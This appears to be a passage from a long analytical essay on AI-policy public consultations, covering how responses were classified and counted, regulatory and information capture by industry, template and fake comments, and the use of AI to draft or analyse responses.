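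Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, sorted the Action Plan responses differently. They read 45 closely and had a language model classify all 10,068. After some manual corrections, they had 16 responses from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" (which included venture capital firms) and 9,318 from "Civil Society". They discarded the other 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague.

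Carvão and colleagues' civil society category is very large because it contains everyone who isn't a technology company or an investor in one. It includes private individuals, universities, governments, JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo and every trade association. If the IAPP's 755 organisations include the 265 technology companies and investors, the remaining 490 or so would make up around 5% of the category, and individuals would make up the rest. AI Progress, a nonprofit coalition whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, filed its own response (AI Progress, 2025), and it also belongs in civil society under the rules that Carvão and colleagues gave the model.

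| Group | Responses | What they raised |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | over 9,000 (IAPP) | Consent and payment for creative work; lost jobs; some wanted AI development to stop |
| Large technology companies | 16 (Carvão and colleagues) | American leadership, energy and data centres; many wanted one federal standard instead of state laws |
| Smaller technology companies and investors | 249 (Carvão and colleagues) | Open models and voluntary standards; investors wanted protection for start-ups from compliance costs |
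| Other organisations | roughly 490, by subtraction | Rights groups wanted bias audits and redress; universities wanted closer work with industry; other companies wanted voluntary standards |

The large companies disagreed on important points, so an average for "industry" would hide their differences. Anthropic wanted developers to test powerful models for national security risks and wanted export limits on some model weights, while Meta argued that restricting open models would help China. IBM and Microsoft emphasized public trust more than OpenAI did.

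If nearly all of more than 9,000 individuals wrote about copyright, the responses can't be what Carvão and colleagues call "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI". A random sample of Americans would presumably have included many people who mentioned something else and some who had no opinion. The responses are better evidence of what a large number of creative workers feared in March 2025, and of what each company was prepared to ask for in public.

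A smaller problem is that Carvão and colleagues discarded comments without meaningful policy input, such as "AI has no place in the future of America". That comment contains no proposal, but it is a clear position. Removing such comments makes sense when collecting ideas, but it biases any measure of opposition.

### What topic modelling can show

Reading 10,000 letters takes a long time, so researchers use software to find patterns in them. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) applied topic modelling and word-frequency counts to the Action Plan responses and to the plan itself, which the White House published in July 2025. It found that individuals were strongly concerned about AI's effect on life, while other groups were more concerned with its development. The plan mostly reflected private-sector concerns about security, policies and development.

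Topic modelling is a group of statistical methods for finding words that tend to occur in the same documents. If "artist", "consent" and "stolen" often appear together, a researcher might label the group "copyright". The best-known version treats each document as a mixture of topics, and the researcher chooses the number of topics in advance. A model with 10 topics might have one on creative work, which a model with 50 might split into music, illustration and publishing. A finding that holds in both models deserves more confidence.

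The method is suited to finding which subjects each group wrote about, because the researcher doesn't have to fix the categories beforehand. Carvão and colleagues did fix theirs, telling their model to choose among six "worldviews". They also told it to prefer the label "Public Interest AI" when a comment was about fairness for creators, so that label was common among individuals partly because of the instructions.

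But a topic model could easily group together people who want opposite things, such as Szymczak and the companies he criticises, because they all write about copyright, training and American innovation. Length can also distort the results. If the researcher counts words instead of responses, a 15-page company response weighs as much as about thirty half-page letters from individuals.

An overlap between the comments and the plan cannot show that the comments influenced the plan. The notice requesting comments said in its first paragraph that the plan would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and spare companies burdensome requirements. Companies that wrote about security and development were addressing goals the administration had already stated, so the plan would have resembled their comments even if no official had read them.

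The IAPP's comparison gives this worry empirical support. It covered only the organisations' comments and found that the plan took up several common requests, including AI education, energy for data centres and cooperation between government and companies. The plan also gave a high priority to opposing "woke AI", which few organisations had stressed, and omitted federal privacy legislation and safeguards for high-risk uses, which many had wanted. The plan therefore covered the private sector's subjects well but adopted only some of its requests.

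A topic the plan leaves out is even harder for a word-counting method to interpret. The plan doesn't mention copyright, which fits the finding that it reflected individuals' concerns less. But in his speech launching the plan, President Trump said copyright enforcement shouldn't go so far that it inhibits innovation. The White House had probably heard the creative workers' complaint and disagreed with it. How much a group's comments change official decisions depends on more than how many of its members wrote.

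### Designing the call

Officials can't make a consultation representative, but they control how hard it is to respond. A longer response period mainly helps groups that rely on volunteers or have to agree a position with their members. Most of these groups would be unable to respond in the nine days Colombia allowed, but could in the twelve weeks the European Commission normally allows. Officials can also open a second, shorter period for replies, as the US Federal Communications Commission often does. Respondents could then answer one another's claims without waiting until the last day to see what others had filed.

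Aaronson and Moreno recommend advertising calls widely through social and traditional media, with help from trusted voices such as celebrities and academics. That would bring in more people, but they would still be self-selected, and a celebrity's followers are not a cross-section of the country. Officials can get more from the same effort by identifying the people a policy will affect and going through organisations that already reach them, such as nurses' unions or benefits advisers. They should approach organisations that disagree with one another, for the same reason that an interviewer should choose seeds from opposed camps.

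Background material needs to explain the issue in plain words and state what officials can still change. Australia's documents were the best of the three, but they still assumed readers knew the basic ideas of AI governance. The simplest improvement is to attach the draft to the call.

Open questions avoid the limits of a fixed list like the UK's four options on copyright and AI, but they can leave officials with ten thousand letters that are difficult to compare. A sensible compromise is to ask everyone three or four plain questions and put the technical ones in an optional second part. Narrow wording alone won't keep a discussion on topic. In September 2025, OSTP's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked people to identify existing federal rules. The Trichordist's *Artist Rights Are Innovation, Too!* urged musicians and other artists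 to answer a White House call on AI policy that closed that October. It told them they needed no legal training and suggested they describe how unauthorised use affected their work.

Officials who mainly want expertise can invite experts to respond. The draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) came with a feedback form aimed at experts from many fields. It received more than 60 submissions, and academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them. Organised interests were better balanced than in any of the three national consultations, but at most a quarter of submissions came from anyone else. That may be fine for a technical draft, but officials writing a policy on how welfare offices use AI should also hear from people who claim benefits. They may have to hold meetings in places those people already go, and pay them for their time.

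Every consultation form should ask whether people are writing for themselves or for an organisation, who employs them, and who funds the organisation. These answers would have prevented much of the confusion over Colombia's academics and the "civil society" responses to the Action Plan. The form should also ask how each person heard of the consultation. This adds only one line, and if 6,000 people name the same newsletter, readers will know where most of the responses came from.

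## How industry shapes what a consultation says

Technology companies and their investors sent under 3% of the responses on the US AI Action Plan, yet the plan dealt mostly with the private sector's concerns. It is hard to prove that such a result is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself at the public's expense.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, uses the term "regulatory capture" only when a policy outcome goes against the public interest and industry's influence on policymakers caused it. This excludes bad policies that no company lobbied for and good policies that companies lobbied for successfully. The economist George Stigler, who made the idea famous in 1971, was thinking of established firms that want strict rules, such as licences, to keep newcomers out. Later scholars also include cases where firms get weak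 rules, or strict rules that nobody enforces.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter warned that a match between a rule and one group's wishes doesn't establish capture. Suppose AI companies ask for 15 days to report a serious incident, campaigners ask for three, and the final rule allows 15. Officials may have given in to the companies, or the companies' engineers may have shown that a report written after three days would be mostly guesswork. To prove capture, a researcher would have to show that three days would have served the public better and that officials would have chosen it without the lobbying. The researcher couldn't establish either from the consultation responses alone.

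In *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, Shapiro describes the 2010 BP oil spill as an apparently clear case of capture, because regulation failed badly and the companies had considerable influence over the agency. AI policy has few cases as clear, partly because many of the rules are new or don't exist yet. Companies also accuse one another of capture. For example, a firm that opposes licensing can describe a rival's support for it as an attempt to shut out competitors. Wei and colleagues doubt that some of these accusations are sincere.

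### Information capture

A company can also gain control of a rule by submitting more information than others can process, which Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, calls information capture. US agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, and the law hardly limits how much anyone can send. A company that may later sue has a reason to put every possible objection on the record. Groups with less money can't keep up with the technical detail and stop taking part, so the agency hears mainly from those who remain.

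If 50 respondents each file 100 pages, reading them all at 20 pages an hour takes 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. A company with ten lawyers can divide the reading and finish in a little over three days, but a charity with one policy analyst will probably read only the summaries.

Wagner stresses that long submissions can wear down a company's opponents even when officials are determined to resist industry pressure and nobody is trying to manipulate the process. A company may send 100 pages because its lawyers are cautious.

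AI policy seems prone to capture. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is a greater danger where technology changes quickly, where companies know much more than regulators, and where a few firms hold most of the resources. All of these conditions hold for advanced AI. But Wagner drew mainly on American pollution rules, which involve long technical records and frequent lawsuits. Companies have less reason to prepare for court when they respond to a request for information that precedes any rule.

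### Before officials ask the public

By the time a consultation opens, officials have usually decided what to ask about and which options to drop. Yackee (2014), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, studied off-the-record contact between lobbyists and US regulators before a rule is proposed. Lobbyists may use this stage to influence the draft or to keep a subject off the agenda. If they block a rule, there is no consultation on it and so no responses for a researcher to study.

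Officials can have a lot of contact with outsiders before a consultation opens. According to a summary on Jotwell, a website where law professors review recent scholarship, a study of rulemaking at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that the agency spent an average of nearly four years preparing each proposal. During that time it had 178 contacts with outsiders per rule, more than twice the number of comments it received after publishing the draft. Contacts with industry outnumbered those with public interest groups by more than a hundred to one. Some of this contact was unavoidable, since officials setting emission limits need to know how factories work, and counting contacts doesn't show what anyone said. But campaigners who first got involved when the comment period opened had missed, on average, nearly four years of these exchanges.

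Suppose a ministry is considering three options: licensing large AI models, registering them, or relying on voluntary commitments. After a year of meetings with developers, it drops licensing and consults on the other two. Most respondents choose registration, and the ministry adopts it. A researcher who compares the responses with the final rule will conclude that the public got what it wanted, although the developers may have persuaded the ministry to drop the option they most opposed before anyone else was consulted.

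Public hearings can also give legislators a lopsided view. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. The 21 people who testified over 15 hours overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. The committee chose its witnesses, so industry's heavy representation was partly the committee's doing.

Companies also keep meeting ministers and officials privately while a consultation is open. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support regulating general-purpose AI are much less supportive in private. If so, a published response may show only what a company is content for voters and journalists to read. A campaign group that replies to it may then be answering the wrong argument, because it can't see what the company told the minister. Officials could partly fix this by asking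 companies to put the main points of any private meeting in the public file before the consultation closes, so that others have time to reply.

### Associations and allies

Companies can also be represented more than once in a consultation. If five companies each send a response, and so do three trade associations that they fund, officials receive eight responses from five companies. Trade associations can still add something, because they can speak for small firms that have no policy staff and have to settle on a position their members will accept. But one interviewee told Wei and colleagues that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus", because governments often defer to it. Two others thought larger companies may have more control over what an association decides, in which case the consensus may mostly reflect the largest members' views.

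Companies also fund academics and think tanks. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already agree with them. The money doesn't have to change what these people say. They are sincere and may be right, but officials hear their view more often than its popularity among researchers would justify.

Researchers have carefully measured the tobacco industry's use of allies. In 2012 the UK government consulted on standardised packaging, which would replace the brand designs on cigarette packs with a single plain one. The four multinational tobacco companies operating in Britain argued that this would hurt the economy and increase illicit trade. In *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’*, Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore (2014) listed all 83 sources the companies cited for those two arguments and obtained 74 of them.

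For each source, the researchers looked for a funding statement in the company's submission and then in the source itself. If they found none, they searched elsewhere for financial ties between its author and the tobacco companies. They found such ties for 35 sources, judged 38 to be independent, and could not classify one.

| | Tied to the industry (35 sources) | Independent (38 sources) |
|---|---|---|
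| Peer-reviewed journal article | 0 | 2 |
| Opinion, not research, data or a strategy document | 23 | 9 |
| Concerned packaging | 32 | 9 |

Of the 42 sources on packaging, 32 were by authors with ties to the industry. The independent sources were generally of better quality, but most were not about packaging. Neither of the two peer-reviewed articles dealt with it.

The companies disclosed their ties to only three of the 35 sources, and in two of those cases the company was itself the author. British American Tobacco, for example, quoted the Tobacco Retailers Alliance's warning that slower service would drive customers to supermarkets. The alliance described itself as a coalition of 26,000 independent shopkeepers. The submission didn't mention that a trade body funded the alliance, and that three tobacco companies, including British American Tobacco itself, funded the trade body. An official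 reading the submissions would have seen shopkeepers, police officers and professors who all seemed to have reached the same conclusion independently.

Evans-Reeves and colleagues worked in a tobacco control research group, so they had a view on the policy, but readers can check their classifications. A bigger limitation is that they covered only the companies' submissions, so they couldn't say whether health campaigners cited better sources. *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations in the consultation* made that comparison for New Zealand's rules on e-cigarettes. It found that 37% of the sources in 21 industry submissions were peer-reviewed, compared with 64% in 36 submissions from health organisations. But 11 of the 18 tobacco-linked sources that industry cited had passed peer review, so officials can't rely on peer review to show that a source is independent.

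The tobacco companies lost in the end. In 2013 the government put the policy on hold to see how it worked in Australia, and in 2015 Parliament passed it. Companies can fill a consultation with evidence from their allies and still not get the outcome they want, although the delay of about two years was presumably worth a lot to the tobacco companies.

The same check would work on AI consultations. A reader can take the five or ten sources a company relies on most, look up who paid for each, and count how many are independent of the industry. This is slow, and Evans-Reeves and colleagues argue that the companies should have to disclose these ties themselves.

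### Do comments change the rules?

Political scientists have studied for decades whether business comments influence US agencies. Early research, including a 1998 study by Marissa Golden, found little evidence that business gained disproportionate influence by taking part. But Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that business commenters had an important influence on the content of final rules while other commenters did not. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

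Carpenter's warning applies here too. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators in which respondents said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. Companies are often well placed to supply these. When an agency corrects a rule because a manufacturer showed that a required measurement was impossible, it is responding to business but also doing its job. The finding of a bias towards business doesn't show how many of the changes were corrections like this.

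Other studies suggest that agencies often respond to comments without changing much. Alexander Love (2026) analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy.

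Counting how often officials mention a group can misstate its influence. Suppose an agency cites 300 comments from companies and changes the rule after 75 of them, and cites 100 from other groups and changes the rule after 50. These figures are invented, but they fit Love's overall finding that about 69% of citations came with no change. Companies had three times as much influence as the other groups if measured by citations, but one and a half times as much if measured by changes. A cited comment from another group was twice as likely to lead to a change.

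Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* found that, for rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when a commenter wanted only clearer language, and significantly less often when the comment was substantive. Agencies wrote detailed replies to legal objections but rarely changed the policy, as one would expect if officials were writing partly for judges.

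In *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, Holm and Goodwin (2025) describe organised interests sending enormous comments that appear aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits, while individuals mostly send mass comments with little new information. They found this pattern in more than 52,000 comments on five climate and energy rules, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, the advocacy group where Goodwin works. A company whose comments don't change a rule may still use the material it filed to win in court, and comparing comments with the final rule would miss that success.

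The share of a company's requests that succeed is also a poor measure of its influence because a company that expects officials to compromise will ask for more than it wants. If it asks for a 90-day deadline and gets 45 days, a researcher may count this as a partial defeat, even though 45 days was all it needed.

These studies cover different periods, agencies and kinds of rule, and they measure influence differently, so I don't think their findings cancel out. The findings have little in common except that comments sometimes matter, and the studies can't detect anything that happened before the agency published its draft.

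### What commenters on AI cite

Tran and colleagues searched comments on AI for signs of information capture, in which companies gain influence by supplying more documentation than everyone else. They used a language model to extract every source from the 2,664 comments that remained after filtering. Business comments contained fewer references than comments from any other kind of organisation. If companies were gaining influence this way, their comments should have contained the most references, especially to technical research.

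| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.2* |

The table shows how many sources each group's comments cited relative to business comments of the same length. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, so a civil society comment of that length would cite about nine. Longer comments cited more, and by the model's estimate a business comment would need to be nearly twice as long as a civil society comment to cite as many sources.

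Trade associations cited over three times as many legal sources as the businesses they often represent. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write from experience while their associations supply the legal argument. Counting the two groups separately may therefore understate industry's combined input to officials.

Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations. They found instead that 38 of the 779 commenters (5%), spread across sectors, made 55% of all the self-citations. These were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. Among cited research articles, universities cited their own work most often, although Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses did. When businesses cited their own research,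 64% of it was in preprints, which hadn't yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

These results count against the idea that companies capture AI policy through public comments alone. But they leave much open, partly because of how Tran and colleagues selected the comments. Their filtering removed mostly individuals, so the figures for individuals describe only the few who wrote at length. They also kept only the first attachment to each submission, which left out any consultant's report that a company had appended. Only 165 submissions had several attachments, but those are where one would look for attempts to fill the record with favorable material.

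Comparing comments of equal length also leaves out part of Wagner's concern, because information capture works through volume. A company that sends 60 pages when a charity sends six puts more material before officials, even if it cites fewer sources per page.

More importantly, a company's information advantage may not appear in its citations. A developer can write that a proposed test would take 90 days without citing a source, because it is drawing on its own knowledge. By Tran and colleagues' measure, that comment contains less evidence than a university's literature review. Officials might still give the comment more weight, even though nobody outside the company can check the claim.

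Tran and colleagues treat citation counts as a sign of each group's role. They call civil society organisations "honest brokers", who widen the range of options before officials, and businesses "issue advocates", who narrow it. That is a generous interpretation, because a campaign group can cite thirty sources that all support the same position. Tran and colleagues didn't examine what each citation was for, and they had no data on outcomes because many of the dockets have not led to a rule.

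### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. A voluntary code of practice gives detailed guidance on how to meet these duties (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, which resembled a negotiation much more than an ordinary consultation does.

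Nearly 1,000 participants joined when the process began in September 2024, including model developers, other companies, academics, campaign groups and rights holders. Independent experts chaired four working groups and published drafts in November, December and March, and the final code followed in July 2025. All participants could comment on the drafts, but the model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

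The most disputed change was to the list of risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The third draft moved discrimination to a secondary list of risks for developers to consider. The final code kept a short compulsory list of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

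Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that developers had privileged access. They said other participants mostly had large online meetings where they could submit questions and vote on them. The Commission defended the workshops by saying that the code was mainly addressed to developers, and it promised to share minutes with the other participants.

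The Commission has a point, because people who have to carry out a procedure know best whether it will work. But this is a better reason to consult them about how to run a test than about which risks belong on the list. People at risk of discrimination have at least as much to say about which risks to include as developers do.

Even so, the shorter list doesn't prove that developers wrote it. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a drafter could honestly conclude that discrimination, which much simpler systems can also cause, belonged elsewhere. The code also didn't become weak throughout. Gardhouse and colleagues find that it demands extensive measures against misuse, which gets relatively little attention in the Act, but they warn that the discretion the code leaves to developers could weaken its effect.

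Developers also had an advantage that would have remained even if every participant had been given the same number of meetings. The code is voluntary, so everyone in the process knew it would achieve very little if no developer signed it. Meta did refuse to sign the final text. A campaign group could have embarrassed the Commission by walking out, but it couldn't have made the code useless.

### Asking experts about capture

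Much of what people say about capture in AI policy comes from interviews, so the doubts about interviews apply to it too. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American experts. They read each interviewee definitions of the key terms, showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy, and asked which mattered most in AI.

Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy such as private meetings and dinners in 13, influence over academics in 10, and companies' control of what they disclose in 9. Information overload, the mechanism closest to Wagner's, came up in only one. That fits Tran and colleagues' results, but in early 2024 there were also hardly any binding American AI rules on which companies could submit masses of documents.

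Most of the interviewees feared that regulation would be too weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's concern and is still the most common form of the capture accusation in public debate. Many worried about how much influence industry had, but most did not believe that it had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, so it is a misreading to cite the interviews as proof of capture.

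Wei and colleagues disclosed more than most authors do, including a description of every interviewee and the interview protocol. They found people through lists of experts, searches and referrals, and they acknowledge that the sample wasn't random. Two interviewees had worked in Congress, one of whom still did, and most of the others came from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The count of 15 therefore shows that agenda-setting is a common concern among people who watch the industry from outside, but not how often companies succeed at it. The table may also have raised the counts, because it is easier to recognise an item on a list than to think of it unprompted.

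*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses news articles instead of interviews. The researchers searched coverage of large global AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage is a useful check on interviews, but a weaker one than it looks, because policy experts read the same newspapers and journalists interview policy experts, so the two sources may share mistakes. Both are also likely to miss private conversations that nobody leaked.

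People who have recently left a company's policy team could describe some of its private conversations with officials. They know what the company asked for and which requests it cared about, and they can often name the official they asked. An interviewer could then ask that official for an account of the same meeting.

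## Counting and summarising the responses

After a consultation closes, officials have to summarise thousands of responses for ministers. The UK's consultation on copyright and AI is a useful example because the government published the results twice, counted in different ways.

The consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and asked when AI developers should need permission to train models on copyrighted work. The four options were to leave the law alone, require a licence in all cases, allow "data mining" (automated analysis of large collections of material) without restriction, or allow it unless the owner opts out. The government told respondents that it preferred the opt-out. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026), many prominent rights holders responded with a "well-coordinated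 campaign" against that option.

The first results appeared in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a progress statement to Parliament. The government received a little over 11,500 responses, 10,112 through its online portal and the rest by email. Over 3,000 followed templates from interested organisations. The government had promised that a person would read every response without help from AI, so the Intellectual Property Office assembled about 80 officials, who noted the themes under each question and whether each response was positive or negative. The department mentions quality checks but doesn't give the share of responses that two officials coded alike, so outsiders can't tell how consistent the coding was.

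The first count of preferences covered only the portal. The second, in the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also included the preferences officials could find in the emails.

| Option | Portal only (December 2025) | Portal and email (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| No change | 7% | 10% |
| Exception with opt-out (the government's preference) | 3% | 3% |
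| Broad exception | 0.5% | "very low" |

Emails made up only an eighth of the responses, but adding them lowered support for licensing by seven points. If the 81% is a share of all 11,520 responses, only about 30% of the emails can have backed licensing, and about the same share must have backed no change. The difference matters less than it seems because many people who chose licensing wanted copyright law to stay as it was, with extra measures to enforce it. Together, the two options got 95% in the first count and 91% in the second. It is therefore safer to report that about nine in ten respondents wanted no new exception than to quote either figure for licensing.

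The 3% figure for the opt-out also does not show that its opponents disagreed with one another. Creative workers feared that AI companies would take their work without paying, while several AI developers feared that so many owners would opt out that the exception would be useless. Over 90% agreed that developers should disclose the sources of their training material, the most popular answer in the report, but they differed on how much detail to require. The News Media Association wanted disclosure down to file names, while technology firms wanted high-level summaries. A minister who saw only the 90% figure might expect a disclosure law to be easy to pass.

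In March 2026 the government dropped the opt-out as its preferred option, citing the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence and the pace of change. It didn't adopt the respondents' favourite either. It proposed to leave the licensing market alone for now and not to extend UK copyright law to models trained abroad, and it will gather evidence on alternatives, such as an exception for scientific research. The UK government's impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was published the same day and didn't put a monetary value on any option or choose one. It cited one survey in which 99% of creators said that developers had scraped their work without consent, and another in which 22% had identified their work in AI training and 63% were unsure. The government had learned from the 11,520 responses which option would meet the most resistance, but it still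 didn't know what any option would cost.

### Three percent of whom?

TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* covered the first count under a headline claiming that "just 3% of the public" agreed with the government. The article correctly describes the roughly 10,000 portal responses, but many readers would see only the headline. The article also wrongly states that the opt-out had the least support, when the broad exception had a sixth as much. IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025) avoided presenting respondents as the public by putting "respondents" in its title.

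The earlier example of AI researchers who answer at different rates can be written as a formula. If q is the true share of the public that favours licensing in all cases, and r is how many times as likely a supporter is to respond as anyone else, then

observed share = qr / (qr + 1 − q)

If the public is evenly split, q is 0.5 and the formula reduces to r / (r + 1). That equals 88% when r is about 7.3. Other values of q need other ratios:

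| True support for licensing | Ratio that produces 88% | Ratio that produces 83% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17 | 11 |
| 50% | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| 70% | 3.1 | 2.1 |

Hardly anyone responds to a consultation, so a sevenfold difference in responses can arise even when the public is evenly split. The UK has roughly 55 million adults. If half of them favoured licensing, the portal's result would mean that about one in 3,100 supporters responded, compared with one in 22,700 of everyone else. A campaign that reaches a few thousand illustrators and musicians can easily produce that gap. Nobody has a comparable reason to defend an exception that might make a research tool slightly cheaper. The UK government acknowledged in its March report that the AI users who responded might not reflect the full variety of sectors that use AI.

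The formula can't be used to tell which row of the table is right. Most of the public may well have supported licensing, but the 88% is weak evidence that they did. Opinion polls can help to establish whether they did.

### Template responses

The third column of that table comes from removing the templates. Of the 10,112 portal responses, 88% is about 8,900. Suppose that 3,000 template responses all came through the portal and all backed licensing, the assumption that lowers the result most. Removing them leaves 5,900 out of 7,112, or 83%. The department described the templates as "just under a third" of the total, although 3,000 is only 26% of 11,500. If the true number was nearer 3,700, the share falls to 81%. The templates therefore didn't create the majority among respondents, but the campaign may also have prompted many people to write in their own words, and nobody can subtract those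 responses.

Whether to remove duplicate letters depends on what the count is for. If officials are collecting arguments, 3,000 copies of a letter contain the same arguments as one copy. In this consultation, one template included the argument that the opt-out would hurt small creators most because they were the least likely to use it. That is a serious point, and officials should address it properly whether they receive it once or 3,000 times.

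Each copy of a template letter is weak evidence of how strongly people feel, because somebody took the trouble to send it. If sending one takes two minutes, 3,000 people have spent 100 hours in total, the same as 50 people who each spend two hours on their own letter. But a minister who has to get a law through Parliament may reasonably care about the 3,000, since people who will send a letter may also vote on the issue.

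People also edit templates. The UK government recorded every response separately and noted that many respondents had built on the template text. An illustrator might paste in four standard paragraphs and add a fifth about a client who replaced her with an image generator. Software that discards near-identical letters could discard that fifth paragraph too. Removing only the shared text and reading the rest would be better.

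Researchers' results can also depend on how they treat duplicates. Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical comments to US agencies into clusters so that mass campaigns wouldn't swamp the other comments. They could link only about 18% of individual comments to a response from the agency. When they counted clusters instead, the share ranged from 27% to 87%, depending on the agency. If an agency answers a campaign's argument once, it can appear to have ignored thousands of people when comments are counted individually, even though it answered the only point they made.

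The best practice is probably to publish the count both ways. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses. Four campaigns supplied 48,345 of them (96%), and the Commission gave the number for each. It merged the answers where a campaign's survey had asked the same question as its own, noting the effect on the volume, and reported them separately where the campaign had worded the question differently. The Commission could do this because campaign responses arrived through separate channels. For the copyright consultation, officials gave only one rounded total for templates, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above with exact numbers.

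### Fake and machine-written responses

Some consultation comments are fake, unlike template letters, which people agree to send. When the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed in 2017 to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, it received more than 22 million comments. In 2021 the New York attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A pro-repeal campaign funded by the broadband industry accounted for more than 8.5 million, filed in the names of real people, most of whom hadn't agreed to it. A 19-year-old college student had used invented names to file another 7.7 million comments supporting the rules.

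Anyone who counted opinions in that docket was mostly counting the output of a few organisers. The two sides had similar numbers of fake comments, so roughly balanced totals would not have shown that the totals were honest. The FCC went ahead with the repeal, and its decision cited some comments individually. Spangher and colleagues report that an earlier researcher, Handan-Nader, had matched about 1,200 of those citations to the comments. A fake comment with no argument probably had little influence on officials who were writing for a judge, but it still influenced journalists and politicians who quoted the totals.

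Officials can test for impersonation by asking people whether they wrote the responses submitted in their names. If they contact 100 respondents at random and all 100 confirm, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the responses are fake. Some people won't reply, and a fake response is more likely than a real one to have a dead email address, so officials should publish the number who didn't reply as well as the number who denied writing a response.

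In 2025, staff at Southern California's air quality regulator checked whether a few of the emails it had received were genuine. The regulator had proposed rules to phase out gas heaters, and its board rejected them after more than 20,000 emails arrived in opposition. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that the emails had come through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-assisted campaigning, and that when staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, at least three said they had written nothing. Three denials don't show that most of the emails were false, but they suggest that staff should have contacted a few hundred people before the vote.

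Language models make letter-writing campaigns harder to detect. Software can group near-identical letters because copies share most of their words. A model can write 20,000 letters that make the same point in different words, and officials who filter out duplicates would count each one as an independent view.

An AI-drafted comment isn't necessarily fake. Someone who struggles with written English or has little spare time may hold a firm view and use a chatbot to express it. In Britain, a service called Objector has sold AI-drafted objections to planning applications since 2025, and its customers do oppose those applications. Officials should care much more about whether a response expresses a real person's view than about whether that person typed it. A rule against AI drafting would be impossible to enforce and would mainly hurt respondents who are honest about how they wrote.

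The content may suffer, though. Spangher and colleagues gave language models a set of proposed US rules, asked how each should change, and compared the answers with the comments people had sent the agencies. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched a real comment. The rest could include good points that nobody had raised, so a low match isn't a failure by itself. But the models' criticisms were also more general than people's, with fewer citations and fewer arguments from experience.

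For most of the models, answers also overlapped most with the claims of government commenters, by as much as 68%, and least with those of labour unions, by as little as 26%. Telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person didn't remove this skew. The test differs somewhat from helping a union member draft a letter, since the member can tell the model what to argue. But a nurse who asks a chatbot to respond to a rule on hospital software without giving it her own notes may send a competent letter that leaves out a fault she sees on every shift.

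### Using AI to read the responses

Reading every response by hand is slow, and governments are increasingly using AI instead. Spangher and colleagues cite at least seven US federal agencies that report using it to help analyse comments. In a trial described in MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), planners around Cambridge cut the time needed to analyse responses from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes.

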